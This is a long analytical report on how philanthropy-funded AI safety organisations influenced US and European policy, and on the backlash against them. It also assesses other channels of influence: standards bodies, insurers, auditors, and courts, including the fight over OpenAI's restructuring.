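The fellowships grew alongside the think tanks. Open Philanthropy advertised a programme that would place fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks starting in 2022. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded at about that time, offers placements of one or two years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon's fellows went to Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense, RAND and the Brookings Institution, and that most had a background in AI or biotechnology.

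Horizon's funding is harder to trace. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Open Philanthropy's seed funding at $2.9 million. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, shows $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. The next two grantmakers listed, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both pass on money for other donors, so although Horizon's funding looks more varied than CSET's, the filings don't show how many independent donors are behind the money.

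### What can be traced to it

The result that critics mention most is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its fourth section directed NIST, the US standards agency, to develop guidance on AI safety, and required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests.

RAND helped write the executive order. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a letter from Senator Ted Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024).

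Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. The official testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. The overlap could mean that RAND shaped the order, or that its official recommended measures he knew were already in the draft. The order might also have included similar measures without RAND, since AI companies, academics and other governments were asking for testing and reporting too. There is good evidence that RAND took part, but it doesn't establish how much difference RAND made. Any effect it had on the order lasted less than 15 months, until President Trump rescinded the order.

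Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are more clearly linked to one person, Ben Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, once in the White House, hired Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the restrictions. But Buchanan was already a professor who had published a book on cybersecurity and statecraft, and Matheny had been a senior intelligence official before CSET existed, so both might have reached the White House without the grant. Matheny got there about two years after CSET's launch, faster than the three years in the worked example, probably because Open Philanthropy had backed people who already had influence.

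The chip restrictions may also have departed from the aim CSET was funded to pursue. Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because it thought officials cared too much about staying ahead, yet the best-known policy connected with CSET's staff was meant to keep China behind. Some safety advocates support export controls because a secure American lead could give developers time to be careful, which would preserve much of the original aim. But if the controls mainly speed up a race, the network helped strengthen the attitude it had set out to correct. Buchanan told the Examiner that he has always worked to ensure that America leads the world in AI and that the technology is safe, which is consistent with either interpretation.

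The effect of the fellowships is the hardest to establish. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for top chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so the only known connection is that the fellow worked there.

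### Exposure

Politico brought the network to wide attention in October 2023, four years and nine months after the first CSET grant. Lazzaro (2023) recounts in Fortune that Politico's reporters found Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Politico portrayed this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to leading AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

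The funding wasn't secret, since Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for the CSET grant and advertised for fellows. But few people read a foundation's grants database, and a voter who phones a senator's office doesn't learn who pays the person answering questions about AI. Journalists can still report a fully disclosed tie as a revelation, though the organisation can at least reply that it hid nothing.

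The report about RAND's part in the executive order followed in December. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes a spokesperson's reply that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. That is a fair description of a think tank, but it doesn't address the complaint about who had paid for research on this topic.

Just before that report appeared, on 14 December, three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST with concerns about the AI Safety Institute it was setting up. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, presents the letter as a call for care in funding safety research. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), the committee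 was worried about how research from groups like RAND might influence the agency. RAND's Matheny had testified before the committee in June (House Science Committee, 2023).

The committee's leaders were not trying to stop the institute. Ten weeks later, three of the six signed another letter, which asked Congress for an extra $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office. The leaders wanted government safety research but also wanted to know who was shaping it, and an institution can survive that kind of scrutiny if its research is sound.

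Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was much more hostile. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny that AI safety was a pretext for censorship. He argued that the executive order let officials decide what AI systems could tell Americans, that RAND had earlier helped the government monitor "misinformation", and that the rules would protect established AI companies from competitors. He demanded a full account of RAND's role, the names of everyone who had worked on the order, and a list of relevant federal grants and contracts since January 2021.

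Some of this was wrong or strained. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, when most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. But much of his evidence about RAND's role came from a Politico report about donors, published nine months earlier. Politico wasn't promoting his theory of censorship, but he used its report as the factual basis for a much broader accusation. His request about federal contracts also shows that the host institution runs a risk the donor doesn't. RAND had earned money from the Department of Homeland Security for unrelated research, and a hostile committee can put pressure on that work too.

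Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to fellows working on policies in which their funder has an interest. This charge of a conflict of interest doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip restrictions.

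But Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The records show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and that the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so Open Philanthropy's money wasn't supporting him while he wrote policy. Anthropic was a new start-up in 2021, and a plan to enrich it through export controls would have required remarkable foresight. The Examiner itself cautions that a donor may support people because they already agree with him.

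Stretton's objection is stronger against fellowships where a non-profit pays the salary. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets the host direct the fellow's work. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and a few have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. If Horizon's defence is accurate, critics have less to fear, but donors who hoped to spread a particular concern about AI are also getting less than they might think. They would be funding a supply of technically competent staff, which is close to what Ngo recommends.

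In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, critics can still question the fact that its budget grows when Anthropic does well.

### GovAI as a suspected foreign agent

Two months after writing to RAND, Cruz wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that studies AI policy and trains people to work on it. In the letter, which is on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he said that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. This law covers those who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person.

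Cruz easily found activity that might count as political, because the law defines it broadly as trying to influence American officials or the public on policy. GovAI had commented on proposed federal policies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and met policymakers in Washington. It belonged to a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute, and a NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models cited its work several times. That week, it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

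Cruz had weaker evidence that GovAI acted on someone else's behalf. He showed that GovAI was foreign, with British leaders and an American branch that he dismissed as a shell with a "virtual office". But being foreign doesn't make an organisation anyone's agent. To show that the British government directed GovAI, he offered little more than the conference and some research collaborations. He also suggested that GovAI was itself the principal, but he didn't clearly identify who its agent would be.

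GovAI told FedScoop that it was a "strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department didn't immediately comment, and the administration that received the letter left office two months later. Cruz, however, was about to become chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) counted him among his party's most influential senators.

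Even a weak legal argument can worry research groups. The law exempts academic and scientific work, but Cruz cited Justice Department advice that any political activity cancels the exemption. On that reading, a foreign university centre that studies AI would lose its exemption if it recommended a policy. Citations in government documents and seats on expert panels also became evidence against research groups, which normally report them to donors as successes. Cruz took several of his examples from GovAI's annual report.

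### Attacks continued, and so did the programmes

The Examiner published its article on Horizon in the second half of 2025. Its article on the White House hires followed in April 2026, five years after Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Documents can therefore revive a controversy long after the people involved have left their posts.

Members of Congress then turned to other targets. In June 2026, three House Republicans asked the FBI and a White House advisory council about foreign campaigns to slow American AI and block its infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2026). The next month, Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in AI policy, particularly by groups linked to China. The summary from Gooden's office (2026) doesn't mention CSET, RAND, Horizon or GovAI, and the footnotes cite Fox News and the Bitcoin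 Policy Institute on a network of left-wing groups.

These inquiries are part of a sustained Republican scrutiny of non-profits over climate policy, charitable funds and foreign influence, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). A security think tank that avoids AI controversies could still face questions because it is a non-profit with a rich donor. Gooden has also proposed a law that would make think tanks disclose large contributions from foreign governments and political parties. The law wouldn't cover an American foundation's gifts, which Politico had objected to.

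The programmes mostly carried on. Gifts to RAND continued, as Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* show. Together with Open Philanthropy's $6 million to RAND's technology centre, these come to $11 million after the first exposure, compared with $16 million before it. RAND received another gift in July 2024. Horizon advertised for a new group of fellows, and *2026 Horizon Fellowship* mentions a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. By the time of the Examiner's article, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

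According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 in the year after Cruz's letter, a record 74 people took its three-month fellowships, and it ran a group in Washington for the first time. It planned a larger presence there in 2026. Its growth in Washington suggests that the threat of registration had not frightened its staff or donors.

CSET's position is less clear. It expected its 2021 grant to last through 2025. It has attracted at least one other funder, the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $275,000 for a year from October 2024 (*Georgetown University*). But Open Philanthropy's last large grant was worth about $13 million a year, roughly 47 times as much, and a centre of that size can't easily change funders to escape criticism of one donor.

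So far, the backlash has not visibly shrunk the organisations much. That is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because their main donor doesn't need votes or customers and could keep paying. The policies were more vulnerable, and a donor can replace a lost grant much more easily than a repealed order. The new administration rescinded the executive order and, by the Examiner's account, the rule restricting chip exports. Exposure of the donors probably wasn't the reason, since Republicans had other objections to both.

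### From safety to security

Governments were also changing how they described the work. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would still test for security risks, but would also guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

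The renamed institutes still test powerful models for dangerous abilities, so they kept much of what mattered to people who worry mainly about catastrophe. But the British institute dropped discrimination, which is the central concern for others. Subjects like this had also made "safety" easy to attack. Cruz's letter on GovAI defined the term by disinformation, bias and environmental harm, and barely mentioned weapons.

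It is hard to tell whether the new names reduced hostility. Governments chose the names for their own reasons, and the American change followed an election, so a quieter reception might be due to the new administration. CSET and RAND are a better test of the security framing because they presented AI as a security issue from the start. Cruz still accused RAND of censorship, and the Examiner still investigated CSET's donor. The placements in Republican offices suggest that the framing made it easier to work with both parties, but it didn't stop people from questioning the organizations' funding.

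GovAI's recent work has broadened in a similar way. In the 2025 report, its director, Ben Garfinkel, asks how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely", and then how they can protect the public. GovAI studied whether data centres are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates and how the US Labor Department could measure AI's effects on jobs. It also kept working on severe risks. One study estimated that if AI enabled substantially more science graduates to make and use a dangerous pathogen, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. GovAI doesn't attribute the wider range of topics to political pressure, and officials' growing interest in the economics of AI could explain it just as well.

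Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues in Transformer for choosing work that serves a government's existing goals as well as safety. One of her examples is using AI to develop vaccines, which would help against engineered pathogens and appeal to ministers who want innovation. Another is monitoring what AI systems can do, which helps governments spot both threats and commercial opportunities. She also suggests preparing for emergencies such as AI-assisted attacks on power or water supplies, since a government would need those plans even if it dismissed the risk of extinction.

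Whittlestone insists that the other benefit must be real, and warns against introducing safety measures under false pretences. Meeting her condition is honest, and it also gives some protection if the AI motive comes to light. If a journalist discovers that the person behind a vaccine programme worries about AI, the health ministry can reply that it wanted the vaccines anyway, which it couldn't do if the programme served only the hidden purpose.

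But this approach won't work for every safety proposal. A ministry that wants growth has no reason of its own to stop a company from training a profitable but dangerous model. Monitoring might give it one if the monitors find something alarming and ministers are willing to act.

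## Case reports: standards bodies, insurers, auditors and courts

An election ended the executive order that RAND had helped write. Standards committees, insurers, auditors and courts depend less on who holds office. They act through procedures such as votes on drafts, the terms of insurance policies and court hearings. Few voters follow these procedures, but AI companies do, and they usually have more staff for it than safety groups have. The main danger is therefore capture, in which companies come to steer the institutions that should restrain them.

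The table gives a rough rating of each channel on its record so far.

| Channel | Speed | Reach over frontier developers | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standards | Slow: five years to the first one | Small, because they cover high-risk uses | High, though the Commission has a veto |
| Insurance | Fast for exclusions, slow for rewards | Small while developers can do without cover | Moderate |
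| Audit | Unproven | Potentially large | High if the developer picks and pays the auditor |
| Courts and attorneys general | Months to years | Large, where existing law applies | Low for judges, higher for private settlements |

### How a European standard gets written

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until what remains is "acceptable". It doesn't explain who decides what is acceptable, or how. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, whose guide to the process comes from staff at two safety organisations, describes six steps:

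1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard and sets a delivery date.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft in one of JTC 21's working groups. They need unanimity or, failing that, consensus.
3. In the "enquiry", the national bodies vote and comment on the draft, and the experts revise it.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
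6. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. A company can ignore the standard and rely on its own reading of the Act, but it has to defend that reading if an authority disagrees.

Consensus gives a single well-prepared expert more influence than she would have in a vote, because the others have to address her objections. But anyone who objects to a clause she proposes has the same power. Working groups sometimes settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial material, even if the standard then covers less than the Commission requested. A demanding safety clause could easily be left out this way.

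Precise rules are also difficult to write for AI. A food standard can limit lead in parts per million because laboratories have decades of experience with lead. Nobody has a comparable number for an acceptable risk from AI, so the standards mostly describe procedures. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. For example, a company could follow every required procedure and still sell a system that discriminates.

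### Safety groups at JTC 21

At least two organisations from the AI safety field have worked on these standards. The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. It planned to turn safety research into "risk checklists" that JTC 21 could use, covering the sources of each risk, the harm it could do and the measures against it. The checklists were to include catastrophic risks. The Lab advertised for two or three analysts to write them in early 2024, at $25 to $35 an hour.

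SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, became more deeply involved in the committee. Its head of standardisation, James Gealy, co-leads the project to write the European standard on AI risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. He also edits an international document on testing advanced language models. His OECD profile, *James Gealy*, lists fifteen years in the space industry, including work on the launch of supply craft for the International Space Station. An engineer with that background can speak to other standards experts as a colleague, which a young AI researcher might find difficult.

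A safety organisation therefore helps to lead the drafting of the standard closest to its concerns. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks to finish the main text sooner, and would return to them in 2026. Whoever wrote those contributions, a catalogue of risks is close to what the AI Standards Lab had set out to provide. This is a fairly exact example of low fidelity, since the general procedure for managing risk went ahead while the list of particular dangers was postponed.

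Even the shorter text took a long time. JTC 21 first met in June 2021, and the draft on risk management went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). By then the committee was more than a year past the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The first finished standard, on the quality management systems that companies need for high-risk AI, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". But a catalogue entry made after the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), listed it as not yet harmonised under the Act, so the Commission had not yet cited it.

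The Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which is encouraging for safety groups, since they can offer expertise. Disagreement also took time, as the group working on risk management had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. The package cut the number of stages and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an AI quality consortium, describes heated debates over working methods and rules on participation.

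The delay then affected the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should not apply until standards and other support were ready. The final amendment instead set fixed dates, moving the rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Companies had lobbied for a postponement anyway, but the missing standards gave them a reasonable argument. A safety expert who sends the committee a hundred pages on disputed risks may therefore help postpone protections already written into law.

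### Who fills the seats

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to count the committee's members, whose names CEN and CENELEC don't publish. Its researchers searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who seemed to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

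The European Commission reported a different breakdown in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It cited an internal questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample count as independents, industry's share falls from 55% to 38%. Neither count is reliable, because the campaigners' depends on which experts use LinkedIn and the Commission's on which experts answered the questionnaire.

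The number of seats is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A multinational can join the national bodies of every country where it has an office. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Trade unions have a guaranteed place in the process but no vote. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards.

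Industry doesn't always get the standard it wants. American technology companies wanted Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, and the dispute delayed work on that subject by more than a year. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable, mainly because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 then wrote its own standard. The Commission had no vote in the committee, but everyone there knew it could refuse to cite the new standard. A public authority with that power is probably a better defence against capture than a few extra seats for safety groups.

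Secrecy makes influence hard to judge. Members are not allowed to reveal who else attended meetings, and the European Ombudsman was still pressing for more openness in April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Confidentiality protects safety experts from political attack, but also protects companies that weaken the experts' clauses. So far, critics of JTC 21 have complained about technology companies, not safety groups. That supports the hope that technical channels attract less backlash, although no clause from a safety group has yet cost a large company much money.

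### What happened to NIST's framework

The United States has relied on a voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards agency NIST published in January 2023. Congress had asked for it two years earlier. The framework advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI. Other institutions can give organisations a reason to follow it. A Texas law of 2025, for instance, provides a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

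NIST's technical style didn't protect it from political pressure. House committee leaders had already questioned how its safety institute would fund outside research when, in July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The instruction didn't affect most of the advice on testing, but it shows that a government can edit a voluntary framework whenever it likes, whereas changing the text of a European standard requires another round of national votes.

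If one standards body loses interest, though, advocates can take the same well-tested text to another. Berkeley researchers designed a guide to general-purpose models for use with NIST's framework, and the AI Standards Lab planned to convert parts of it into contributions to JTC 21.

### How an insurer could reward safer conduct

Insurers have a reason to care about safety because they pay when something goes wrong. Suppose an AI company faces a 2% chance each year of a $100 million claim. The expected loss is $2 million a year, and the insurer will charge at least that. If better testing reduces the chance to 1%, the fair premium falls by $1 million, so testing that costs less than that saves the company money. The insurer can also refuse to cover an untested product or send inspectors before it renews a policy.

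In 1835, the Rhode Island mill owner Zachariah Allen failed to get a lower fire insurance premium for a mill he had made safer, so he and other owners founded their own mutual insurance company. They inspected one another's factories and refused the dangerous ones. In 1894, William Merrill used money from fire insurers to set up a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark is still on household appliances.

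These insurers had advantages that an AI insurer lacks. Fires were frequent, so they could learn which precautions worked. Their causes changed slowly, and a laboratory could test a lamp cheaply. The mill owners also paid for one another's losses, so they had a strong reason to turn away careless members.

Nuclear power is more like AI because its worst accidents are rare and enormous. In 1957, American insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover for each reactor. The Price-Anderson Act added $500 million from the government and capped what victims could claim. Congress later required reactor operators to share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators founded an institute to inspect one another, and their mutual insurer took the institute's ratings into account. The arrangement seems to have improved safety,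 but it needed a federal law, a federal regulator and a frightening accident.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often have better information than officials because they collect claims data from thousands of customers. Insurers also compete, so one that misjudges risk loses either customers or money. On this view, an insurance contract can serve as a set of safety rules that the insurer has a financial reason to get right.

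Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Research into prevention is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. A customer who becomes safer with one insurer's help may switch to a cheaper rival the next year. Insurers usually find it easier to raise the price, cap the payout or exclude the risk. Fewer accidents also mean smaller premiums in the long run, so the industry as a whole has mixed incentives to improve safety.

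Both accounts fit some markets. The mutual companies overcame the problem of copying because their customers owned them. Cyber insurers long relied on short questionnaires and became stricter about basic security only after a wave of expensive ransomware attacks around 2020. AI insurance currently looks more like the early cyber market because claims are few, the products change within months, and an insurer can't easily check what a developer tells it.

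### Exclusions came first

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI, so a company could hope that its ordinary cover would pay for a chatbot's mistakes. Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it, according to the law firm Fenwick. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims about AI systems.

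In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for harm arising from generative AI. Its definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any system trained on data that can create "content or responses". Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote another that excludes any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI. Both law firms advise policyholders, so they have a reason to stress how broad the wording is. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found in July that more insurers were filing for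 such exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely they applied until policies came up for renewal.

A blanket exclusion does not directly improve safety, because a hospital that tested its AI system for a year loses its cover along with one that installed the same system overnight. Abraham and Schwarcz would predict such exclusions, since excluding a risk is cheaper for an insurer than understanding it. Exclusions could still help if they push companies to buy dedicated AI insurance from an insurer that examines their systems.

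The market for AI insurance is small. Testudo, a start-up, told S&P Global that it wanted to begin underwriting early because AI would affect every line of insurance. Armilla began selling AI liability cover through the Lloyd's market in London in 2025. That year, former employees of Anthropic and the testing organisation METR launched the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with $15 million. It combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents and an audit against that standard.

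The Underwriting Company is one of the few institutions that people from the safety field have founded inside another industry. Its founders can choose what the audit tests, so fidelity to the field's concerns starts high. But most of their customers are businesses that sell or use AI agents, and these businesses care about leaked data and wrong answers. An insurer that demanded expensive tests for loss of control would probably lose them to a competitor that didn't.

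### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works worst for the disasters that most concern AI safety researchers. Suppose a developer and its insurer could together pay at most $10 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But victims could collect at most $10 billion, so the insurer's expected payment, and the fair premium, is only $10 million a year.

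The premium therefore reflects only 1% of the risk. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to society but saves the developer only $5 million in premiums, so a developer guided by insurance prices would reject it if it cost $20 million. The premium would include nothing for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Insurers also depend on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from customers who have no losses can cover the claims of those who do. If thousands of companies build products on one model, a single fault could cause losses at all of them in the same week. An insurer might be able to afford one $400 million claim but not 10,000 smaller claims at once.

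Frontier developers may not need insurers much. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. A company that can raise billions from investors can turn down an insurer that wants to inspect its training runs. Because smaller companies can't, insurers have more influence over the businesses that use AI than over the few that build the most capable models.

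Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The developer would then pay, while still solvent, for the uninsurable risk it took. Weil would also require developers to hold insurance. An insurer facing those damages would have good reason to ask about catastrophic risk. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which would be hard even for an actuary.

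### Auditors and the people who pay them

Auditors can examine parts of a company's work that insurers usually don't. In a typical safety audit, the developer states what it will do, such as test every new model for certain dangerous abilities. The auditor then examines records, interviews staff and reports whether the developer did it. Regulators, insurers and courts can use the report. In 2026, Illinois addressed audits in Senate Bill 315, and California pursued a public registry of AI auditors. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, had proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their names and collect complaints about them.

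A registry helps customers find an auditor and makes misconduct easier to report. It does not fix the main problem, the auditor's conflict of interest, if the developer still chooses the auditor and pays the fee. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Andersen's accountants were subject to many professional rules, but they did not want to lose Enron as a client.

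Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to check their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that compared this arrangement with a new one for randomly chosen factories. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

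The same design could work for AI, with developers paying into a fund and a state agency assigning auditors at random. This requires a pool of competent auditors, but few people outside the AI companies know how to test a frontier model. Many of those who do depend on developers for early access and may later want jobs with them. Auditors in Gujarat could also compare a reading with a legal limit, whereas no agreed measurement can show that an AI company's safety plan is good enough. An AI auditor can still check whether the company followed its plan.

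A badly drafted audit law can fail even if the auditors are independent. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law let employers decide whether their software was covered, so outsiders could not tell whether they were complying. An audit law for frontier AI developers should be easier to enforce because there are few of them.

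### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Courts and attorneys general had power over OpenAI before anyone passed a law about frontier AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and later created a company that it controlled. Under American law, a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and the state attorney general can intervene if they don't. OpenAI was registered in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could intervene.

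In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for the charity to give up control of the company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competing AI company, had already sued to stop a conversion. The youth-led policy group Encode filed a brief supporting his request for an immediate halt. The judge refused the request in March 2025 but offered an early trial. In April, former OpenAI employees, Nobel laureates and law professors wrote to the two attorneys general. A coalition of more than 50 Californian charities, many with no connection to AI safety, separately pressed California's attorney general.

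In May, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. It credited conversations with civic leaders and with both attorneys general. In October 2025, the two states allowed the restructuring on conditions:

- The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. It also received a stake of about 26%.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
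- The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The terms came ten months after OpenAI's announcement, compared with a three-year delay in the worked example. They also cover the most important decision, whether to release a model. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring and OpenAI was in a hurry.

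A weakness of the conditions is that the directors were at first largely supervising themselves, since almost everybody on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chaired the safety committee. Nobody can know how far the campaign changed the outcome, because both offices had a duty to examine the deal and Delaware had begun to do so before the open letter. The campaigners at least gave the officials legal arguments and showed that people outside the technology industry cared.

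### The subpoenas

OpenAI fought back through the same legal system in 2025, when its lawyers sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, at his home. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted a record of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

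OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who funded the company's critics. Companies in a lawsuit routinely look for hidden coordination, and Musk had an obvious commercial interest. But Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode, and messages with legislators about a separate bill have little bearing on who paid for a brief. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

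One of the subpoenas went to the San Francisco Foundation, a respected, long-established community charity that had helped to organise the Californian coalition. An institution with other work to do may well withdraw after one such experience, while a group that exists to criticise AI companies will probably carry on. Johnston added that he could not find an insurer willing to cover his organisation afterwards, so the legal fight also partly closed off another channel, insurance.

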